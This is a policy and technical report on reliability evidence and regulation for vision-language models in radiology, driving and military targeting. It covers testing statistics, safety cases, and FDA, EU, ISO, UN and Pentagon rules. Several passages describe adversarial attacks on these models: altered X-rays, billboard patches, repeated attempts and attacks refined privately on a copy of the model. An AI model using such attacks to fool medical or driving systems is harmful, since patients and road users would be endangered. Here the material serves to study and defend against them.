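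The calculation assumes that the risk is the same on every mile and that each mile is independent of the others. It also assumes that the car doesn't change, that the test roads resemble the roads where people will use it, and that the human benchmark is known. Kalra and Paddock point out that the benchmark changes over time. In 1994, the US death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles. The independence assumption is especially doubtful for a VLM. If it misreads a new kind of roadworks sign, it may do so every time, so driving past that sign a thousand times is closer to one independent trial than to a thousand.

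### What a software update does to old evidence

Strictly, a software update restarts the test, because the earlier miles were driven on the old software. Developers update their software far more often than every 275 million miles, so applying this rule would make the evidence nearly useless. Counting all the old miles is no better, because an update can introduce a fault.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, propose a method in between. They use Bayes' rule, but ask the assessor for only a few beliefs and then assume the least favourable probabilities consistent with them. In their example, the assessor is 90% confident (odds of 9 to 1) before any road testing that a car is 100 times safer than a human driver. A car exactly as dangerous as a human driver has a 47% chance of covering 69 million miles without a death, and the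 much safer car almost certainly will. The odds therefore rise to 19 to 1 (9 divided by 0.47), which is 95% confidence, after a quarter of the distance in the table. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence needs 476 million miles.

The table shows how many more miles without a death the car needs after an update, depending on how confident the assessor is that the new version is no worse than the old one.

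| Confidence that the update made nothing worse | Further miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

If the assessor is 80% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, the new version needs more miles than the old one did. The 69 million miles were enough for the old version only because the assessor had strong engineering reasons to trust it. For the new version, the calculation replaces those reasons with this weaker belief.

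Zhao and colleagues assume the 90% comes from a simple backup system that engineers can verify by conventional methods, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. Engineers cannot verify a VLM that way, so they have no good basis for using the shorter distance for a car that relies on one without such a backup.

Old evidence also loses value when a system's surroundings change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of an unchanged car moving from winter to summer driving, with an assessor who is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios then count for as much as about 120 failure-free summer ones. The paper describes the two usual practices as discarding old evidence and reusing all of it. Giving the winter evidence partial credit is more useful than discarding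 it. The method doesn't yet cover software updates.

A hospital may not know that its model has changed. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, note that outside companies can update a model without the product's developer having any control over it. A buyer would need a contract that fixes the model version, or at least requires enough notice to repeat the tests.

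### Why attackers break the statistics

The rule of three works only if the test cases resemble the cases the system will meet, and an attacker chooses cases unlike those in the test. Suppose a model misreads one image in a billion. It would almost certainly pass a test with three million random images, which would put its failure rate below one in a million. An attacker who can compute one of the misread images can still make the model fail every time. Testing LLaVA-1.5 on a random sample of photographs, however large, would not have shown that the strongest attack by Malik and colleagues could cut its accuracy to zero.

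An attacker can also try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $s$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is $1-(1-s)^k$. With a 1% success rate and 100 attempts, that is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

A model that blocks 99% of attacks will probably let at least one through if a fraudster uploads 100 altered X-rays to an insurer's website. To keep the chance of a successful attack below 5% over 100 attempts, the model would have to block about 99.95% of them.

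Attempts are rarely independent, which can help either the attacker or the defender. Uploading the same picture 100 times gains an attacker little if the model always gives the same answer. But an attacker who learns from each reply will do better than the formula predicts. Someone with a copy of the model can make all the attempts in private and send only the picture that works, so the operator's records would show only one attempt, which succeeded.

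### What can stand in for a failure rate

A developer can't honestly state one failure rate that covers all attackers, but can state which attackers the system should withstand. A hospital's threat model might include patients who bring their own scans on a disc but exclude intruders who can already edit the hospital's records. Specifying the attackers makes the robustness claim testable and shows which attackers the hospital must guard against by other means.

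The testers should then use adaptive attacks, with at least the knowledge and access the attacker has under the threat model. They should report their best attack, along with the time and number of attempts it took, because an average over many weak attacks would hide it. If the testers fail to break the system, that is still weaker evidence than a failure rate, since a more skilled attacker may succeed. A mathematical certificate, such as one from randomised smoothing, avoids that doubt, but only for changes to the input much smaller than those real attackers make.

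A system that is easy to fool can still be safe enough if little depends on its answer. A hospital might let a VLM's report trigger an ultrasound but never a chest tube, and an insurer might limit how many images one customer can submit. A developer can also increase use in stages. After 3,000 cases without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%, so if conditions stay the same, the next 1,000 cases should bring no more than about one failure on average. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes earlier work that ties each stage of a car's deployment to the evidence from the stages before it.

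Monitoring a system in use can reveal failures that testing missed, but only if someone recognises them, which is hardest for omissions. False alarms can also be hard to recognise. Salako and Muhammad examine a safety monitor that can overrule a car's planned path. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may still have been unnecessary, so an analyst has to reconstruct what would have happened without it. They also show that failure counts that don't separate false alarms from misses can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

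Ordinary safety tests can also give false comfort, because a model may give the right answer for the wrong reason. *EviSafe* (Li and Liu, 2026) presents 1,181 scenarios of images and text, plus 2,452 variants that change the evidence on which the safe response depends. Its tests concern whether a VLM should comply, warn or refuse, but the approach would suit medicine too. If a model still reports a pneumothorax after someone has edited it out of the X-ray, the model's correct answer on the original image is poor evidence that it can read X-rays.

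### As good as a person, or no avoidable harm?

Someone still has to decide how low the error rate should be. One common answer is that the system should be at least as safe as the person or system it replaces. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues find versions of this principle in transport safety and in US medical device regulation. The argument for it is that delaying a safer system leads to deaths it could have prevented. Traffic crashes killed 32,719 people in the US in 2013, so if driverless cars with a 10% lower death rate had done all the driving, about 3,300 fewer people would have died. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that these cars might improve faster and save more lives overall if they were allowed on the road early, but warns that a public backlash after a crash could stop the industry.

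The average person is a low standard for some tasks. According to Kalra and Paddock, drunkenness plays a part in 41% of fatal US crashes, so a car that merely matched the average driver would be more dangerous than a sober driver. An average can also hide harm to particular groups, because a system might do better overall but worse for cyclists or for patients with darker skin. Sadanandan and colleagues found that only four of 34 studies of medical VLMs analysed fairness between groups of patients.

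The quality of existing practice is often unclear. Lee and colleagues observe that new AI systems are often compared with people or software that nobody ever formally certified. An army that doesn't know how often its officers approve a wrong target can't show that a VLM does no worse. Undetected errors can also accumulate when each version is compared only with the last. If each version could have a 5% higher error rate than the one before without a test detecting it, ten updates could raise the error rate by 63%.

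The rival standard is that a system should cause no avoidable harm. Under it, a developer who knew that a model misread STOP paddles in low sun couldn't excuse a crash by pointing out that human drivers crash more often. This matches how most people think about blame. Taken literally, though, it would block nearly every system, because a developer can always avoid some harm by testing longer or not releasing the product. It also leaves out the harm that existing practice does to people in the meantime.

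The two standards work better together. For each serious kind of error, a system should at least match a competent, attentive person, and the developer should then fix any known failure whose repair costs little compared with the harm it prevents. If the system can't meet the minimum for one kind of error, the developer can restrict its use so that it no longer makes the decisions in which that error arises. Deliberate attacks need their own standard, because they cause hardly any of the errors counted in the average human error rate.

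### What a safety case needs

A safety case combines this evidence into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Lee and colleagues divide it into claims, arguments and evidence. The claim might be that a drafting model misses fewer than 1% of large pneumothoraxes, and the evidence might be 300 X-rays of large pneumothoraxes with no misses. The argument has to include reasons to believe that those 300 patients resemble future ones and that the hospital will run the model that was tested.

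A well-structured safety case can still leave out the most important risks. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) builds a safety case for SimLingo, a model that drives in the CARLA simulator from camera images. The case's top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, and much of the argument concerns whether the model rejects dangerous instructions from passengers and accepts safe ones. The paper leaves adversarial instructions and inconsistencies in perception to future work, so the case doesn't yet address either of the failures that matter most for this report.

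A safety case for a VLM in any of the three sectors would need at least the following:

- The operating conditions, and the exact version of the model, its prompt and the software around it.
- The cost assigned to each kind of error, who assigned it, and the error limits that follow, with separate limits for fabrications and omissions.
- Results on new cases that resemble the intended use, giving the number of trials, the failures and the upper bound on each serious failure rate. Groups that could fare worse than average need their own figures.
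- Tests with missing, wrong and edited images to show that the answers depend on what the image contains.
- Calibration measured on poor images as well as clear ones, if anyone will use the model's confidence to make decisions.
- A threat model, and the best results of testers who knew the defences and tried to defeat them.
- The error rate of the reviewer and the model working together at normal speed, compared with the reviewer alone.
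- Proof that any backup works when the VLM is wrong, including how often both fail on the same case.
- A plan for finding failures in use, with a named person who can switch the system off and rules for which tests to repeat after an update.
- The known failures that remain, and why the operator considers them acceptable.

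## What do regulators, standards and armed forces require today?

As of December 2026, no US, EU or UN rule sets a maximum hallucination rate for a VLM. Regulators usually let the developer choose an error limit and then judge whether the evidence supports it. Several rules cover deliberate manipulation, but most deal with breaking into a system rather than showing it a misleading picture.

The documents also differ in legal force. A law or regulation binds companies, and a regulator can block sales or impose fines. Guidance describes what an agency recommends, but a company may satisfy the law in another way. Industry standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. A military directive binds the forces under the ministry that issued it, but the ministry can change it.

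### US rules for medical software

In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating disease. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports doctors' decisions, but not software that analyses medical images. A company therefore needs FDA authorisation to sell a VLM that drafts X-ray reports. A general-purpose chatbot usually isn't a medical device, even if a doctor shows it an X-ray, because its maker doesn't market it for diagnosis.

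Most radiology software reaches the market through a 510(k) clearance, which requires the company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices this way in 2025, according to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*.

The agency's main advice on AI is the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which was still a draft in July 2026. The FDA has put the final version on the "B-list" of its guidance agenda, below its priorities. In the draft, the FDA recommends that companies:

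- test on data from hospitals that did not supply the training data, perhaps from at least three sites in different parts of the country
- fix the criteria for success in advance and report results for subgroups of patients
- show that users understand the output
- explain any difference between the version they tested and the version they sell.

A company that followed this advice would learn a good deal about how often its model hallucinates, but the draft contains no error limit and none of it is compulsory.

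After a device is released, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA. But they don't generally have to submit a plan for monitoring accuracy with a 510(k) application, although the FDA can require one for particular types of device.

The FDA has been firmer about relying on radiologists to catch errors. In October 2025, Harrison.ai asked it to exempt companies from reviews of some new radiology products if they already had clearance for a similar one. In return, the companies would monitor the products after release, according to Carey's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*. Harrison.ai argued that radiologists would readily detect any changes that affected safety.

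The FDA refused in April 2026, replying that a patient's true condition may not be known until after a misdiagnosis. With a suspicious mammogram, for example, a doctor often can't tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy. The agency also noted that, over several years, it had put on hold every application it eventually cleared under one product code, for reasons that included weak performance testing. Many of the companies that applied already had a clearance. The decision concerned software that detects, diagnoses or prioritises, but its reasoning applies at least as well to software that drafts reports, where a missing sentence is hard to notice.

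### Device security and altered images

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets binding cybersecurity requirements for medical devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Their makers must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, maintain processes that keep the device reasonably secure, and list its software components. The FDA's non-binding guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), explains how to comply. It interprets "can connect" to include even a device with only a USB port.

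The draft AI guidance lists adversarial examples as a risk, which it calls "model evasion". The minimum tests it recommends are fuzz testing and penetration testing, and neither is designed to find an adversarial X-ray. Fuzz testing feeds software malformed or unexpected inputs, whereas an adversarial X-ray is a valid image file. Penetration testers look for ways to break into a system, but a patient can bring in an altered scan on a disc without breaking in. A company could therefore do both kinds of test without checking whether hidden text changes a diagnosis.

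FDA reviewers can still ask for more. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* reports a dramatic increase in AI-specific security questions since the draft came out. It gives data management, access to personal data and data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from) as examples, but doesn't mention altered scans.

### Validating a report with thousands of possible findings

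The FDA normally judges imaging software on a narrow task, such as detecting one disease in one kind of scan. A drafted report can contain thousands of findings, each with a location, a severity and perhaps a change since the last scan. Blankemeier of Cognita told Palmer that testing every finding would be "infeasible".

The rule of three implies that showing a miss rate below 1% for one finding requires about 300 positive cases, so 1,000 findings would require about 300,000. Collecting 300 examples of a finding that appears in one X-ray in 10,000 would take about three million X-rays.

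False findings are just as difficult. If a model checked for 1,000 findings with 99.99% specificity for each, and its errors were independent, it would still report at least one false finding on nearly one in ten normal X-rays. Sham Sokka of DeepHealth, which also makes radiology AI, told Palmer that drafting reports therefore requires high specificity as well as the high sensitivity that developers have traditionally aimed for.

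A single rate pooled across all findings can hide a complete failure on one of them. If a test contains 3,000 positive cases and ten of them show a rare fracture, a model that misses all ten can still score 99.7%. A safer compromise would be to test each dangerous finding separately, pool the minor ones, and have radiologists check a sample of whole reports for anything the other tests don't cover. Aidoc's breakthrough designation covers only four life-threatening findings, which makes the claim testable. But if a product also drafts the rest of the report, that part needs evidence too.

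In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on such problems, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not change policy. According to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), it proposes rating each software function by how much it does without supervision and how serious an error would be. The FDA would then assess competence somewhat as medicine assesses doctors, with benchmark tests followed by evidence from real patients or supervised use. One option is a "shadow deployment", in which the software runs on live cases without affecting care, as the pneumothorax alerts did in the study by Huang and colleagues.

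Lenz objects that the paper doesn't explain how a developer should set the requirements that determine acceptance criteria, which arguably has to be done before choosing any test. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. This would be risky for drafted reports, because omissions are the errors that monitoring is least likely to reveal. Lenz notes that the agency has been reluctant to make such trades in practice.

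Binding FDA rules may be years away. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and that the key guidance followed years later. The agency also has more than 500 comments to consider, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

Meanwhile, individual decisions may influence later ones. In a predetermined change control plan, a company describes future updates and how it will test them, and the FDA approves the plan in advance. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the FDA's final guidance on these plans. They suit changes that a company controls, but a product built on another firm's model may change without notice. The discussion paper includes a question about how contracts or technical controls could address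 this.

### When does a model become a medical device?

On 12 August 2026, six days before the discussion paper came out, Mosaic Clinical Technologies asked the FDA to clarify when a VLM for medical images counts as a device. Mosaic is the technology arm of Radiology Partners, the largest radiology practice in the US. It is unclear whether a model counts as a device if a company sells it for diagnosis but expects each hospital to fine-tune it on its own data. If the model counts only as a component, the company may be able to avoid FDA review by leaving the last training step to the hospital.

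Mosaic argues that a VLM designed, trained and marketed for diagnostic imaging is already a device, whatever the customer does to it later, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology Partners unit Mosaic petitions FDA on imaging AI regulation*. It adds that doctors' freedom in practising medicine doesn't protect a company that distributes such a model commercially. RT Medical, in a blog post on the petition, reports a further complaint that some developers use their contracts to disclaim responsibility for their models' reliability. That would leave much of the risk with the radiologists who use the models.

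The FDA evaluates finished devices, and fine-tuning can change a model so much that testing the original would reveal little about the version a hospital uses. That is a reason to test the final version, but it doesn't justify leaving both untested. Mosaic also has a commercial interest, because Radiology Partners owns Cognita, which is seeking authorisation for its own drafting model, and competitors that skip the FDA could reach hospitals sooner.

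The discussion paper left the question open. Under its own rules, the FDA has to respond to the petition within 180 days, by early February 2027, but its response can be tentative.

### The EU's Article 15

The EU's AI Act addresses both hallucination and manipulation more directly than US law. Article 15 requires "high-risk" AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Makers must state their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. The systems must resist errors and faults as far as possible, for example by having a backup. Where appropriate, they must also be protected against poisoned training data and adversarial examples, which the article mentions by name.

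The article sets no numerical limit, so much depends on what "appropriate" means. Technical standards should eventually make the term more specific, but many are still in development. Article 14, a related provision, requires that the people overseeing a system be able to stay aware of automation bias. This duty is useful, although awareness alone does little to stop people accepting wrong advice.

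These requirements don't apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Until then, a report-drafting VLM has to comply with the EU's medical device regulation, which requires reliable software, protection against unauthorised access, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents, but doesn't mention adversarial examples.

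From August 2028, makers will have to comply with both laws. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that AI-based medical devices are automatically high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess them, as it does for most diagnostic imaging software. The industry had lobbied to deal only with device law and won a partial concession, since the European Commission may lift AI Act requirements that duplicate device rules. The Commission has also proposed revising device law so that the AI Act would apply to medical devices only to a limited extent. If it passes, the revision could weaken Article 15's explicit protection against adversarial examples unless the new device rules include an equivalent.

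### Car standards for faults and misread scenes

The car industry's best-known safety standard, ISO 26262, covers faults, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. Engineers rate each hazard by severity (up to 3), exposure, meaning how often the dangerous situation arises (up to 4), and controllability, meaning how hard it is for people to avoid the harm (up to 3). Ratings that add up to 10 put the hazard in class D, which has the strictest requirements, while totals of 9, 8 and 7 give classes C, B and A. A steering failure at motorway speed probably totals 10. For class D, the suggested target is less than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours.

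That target doesn't cover a VLM that reads STOP as SLOW in low sun, because every part of the car may be working as designed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this kind of harm and is the closest fit to hallucination. Engineers look for "triggering conditions", such as low sun on a handheld sign, that expose a weakness in the design. They then improve the system or restrict its use, and test whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They must also search for dangerous situations that nobody has thought of yet. The standard applies whether a model invents details or omits them, but the developer decides how much risk is acceptable.

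ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI. It covers the choice of training data, evidence of a model's safety, and monitoring in use. UL 4600 requires a safety case for vehicles that drive without human supervision, and it lists many hazards that the case must address. It sets no minimum score and prescribes no road test, so it is flexible enough for a VLM. However, a weak safety case can pass unless the assessor is competent and independent.

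Adversarial patches, such as one on a billboard, don't fit neatly into these standards. ISO 21448 leaves deliberate attacks to cybersecurity standards, chiefly ISO/SAE 21434, which mainly concerns attacks on a vehicle's electronics and software, but an attacker can put up a patch without breaking into either. A careful manufacturer would test for patches under both standards, but at a careless one, the safety and cybersecurity teams could each assume the other was responsible.

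### Binding rules for automated driving

US carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the federal government doesn't approve a driverless system before it goes on the road. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. It also requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving, and since June 2025 they have had five days to report the most serious ones. Companies don't have to report a car that misreads a sign without crashing, so a dangerous weakness can go unreported until someone is hurt. States can add their own conditions, and California requires permits for testing and commercial service.

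In 2024, NHTSA issued a federal rule requiring new cars to brake automatically for vehicles and pedestrians, with compliance due in 2029. It is one of the few rules to test for both failure to brake and needless braking. It doesn't test how well a car's system interprets unusual scenes.

Many other countries follow UN regulations, under which an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. Regulation 157 covers systems that drive on motorways while a person stays ready to take over. It compares the system with a model of an attentive driver who brakes 0.75 seconds after recognising a danger. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to manage cybersecurity risks and report on them at least once a year, and Regulation 156 governs software updates. In January 2026, a UN working party agreed on a broader draft regulation that would require a safety case for automated driving. The formal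 vote was due in June, and new UN regulations take at least six months to enter into force, so the new regulation could not bind carmakers before 2027.

The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles is unusual in suggesting a numerical limit, one death per 10 million hours of operation. The limit is only indicative, and it covers the whole vehicle, so a manufacturer could meet it with a VLM that is often wrong if other parts of the car prevented the crashes.

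The EU is supposed to write the principles of the AI Act's Article 15 into vehicle law rather than apply the article directly to cars. The Digital Omnibus moved machinery, which includes many robots, to the same arrangement. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* obliges the Commission to add the high-risk requirements to the machinery rules, with August 2028 as the intended date.

### Weapons and targeting software

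The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last substantially revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each strike. Most weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, although the deputy defence secretary can waive this requirement in an urgent case.

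The directive is fairly strong on manipulation. It requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts and uses practical countermeasures, and new tests after significant changes. For a VLM, these tests should include camouflage, decoys and misleading writing. Test results are rarely public. The Pentagon also has less capacity for independent checks because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office that oversees major operational tests to about half its staff in May 2025.

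It is less clear how far the directive covers software such as Maven, which recommends targets for many weapons without being part of one. If an officer makes the final choice, the senior review for autonomous weapons doesn't apply. A false label could then lead to a strike, as in Minab, without anyone breaking the directive's rules on autonomy.

Britain's JSP 936, published in November 2024, applies to AI across the Ministry of Defence, including software that only analyses information. Teams must assess the risks, assign responsibility to named people, and test and monitor their systems. The rules are mandatory within the ministry, but they set no maximum error rate.

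Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to check whether a new weapon or method of warfare would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The US hasn't ratified the protocol, but it reviews weapons under its own policy. States disagree about whether software that only advises an officer needs such a review. An update can also change a model's behaviour after the review is complete.

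The laws of war also apply to the strike itself, whether a person or a machine identified the target. Attackers must take feasible precautions to verify that the target is military. Under the protocol, they must presume that a school is civilian if there is doubt. This presumption matters more than any AI policy when a model mislabels a school as a barracks, but it only protects the school if someone doubts the label.

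The AI Act doesn't fill these gaps, because it excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company also sells the same system for civilian use, the Act covers the civilian use.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In January 2026, Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic, whose model Claude the military already used, wanted to rule out its use for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's best models are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons and would put soldiers and civilians at risk.

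The Pentagon responded that it had no interest in either use, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that restricts the company's role in defence work. In court, the government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk.

The published evidence on VLMs supports caution about letting them choose targets on their own. The Pentagon reasonably argues that a private contract is a poor place to restrict this, since a competitor can accept the work without the restriction. But the public rule on autonomous weapons is also weak, because the department that wants to use these weapons can waive or rewrite it.

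Two courts have reached opposite results on two designations of Anthropic, each made under a different law. In August, a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Both cases concern the designations, so neither is likely to settle how reliable a model must be before it controls a weapon.

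### Requirements by sector

"Gap" marks a point on which there is no specific public requirement.

| | US healthcare | EU healthcare | Vehicles | Armed forces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical error limit | Gap: the company proposes a target and the FDA judges it | Gap: "appropriate" accuracy, from August 2028 | Indicative EU limit on deaths for the whole vehicle; gap for misread scenes | Gap |
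| Adversarial testing | Fuzz and penetration tests recommended; gap for altered scans | Protection against adversarial examples from August 2028; gap for an agreed test | Cybersecurity management under UN rules; gap for patches and false signs | US weapons: tests against an adapting enemy; unclear for separate targeting software |
| Human role | Tests of whether users understand the output recommended; gap for a minimum review | Effective human oversight from August 2028 | UN Regulation 157: a driver ready to take over; none on board in driverless cars | US: "appropriate" human judgement; gap for a minimum review time |
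| Monitoring after release | Security plan required; accuracy plan usually optional | Required by device law | UN: yearly cybersecurity reports; US gap for routine monitoring of misread scenes | UK: required; US: new tests after significant changes |
| Incident reporting | Deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions | Serious incidents | US: crashes; gap for misread scenes without a crash | Gap: no public duty to report AI errors |
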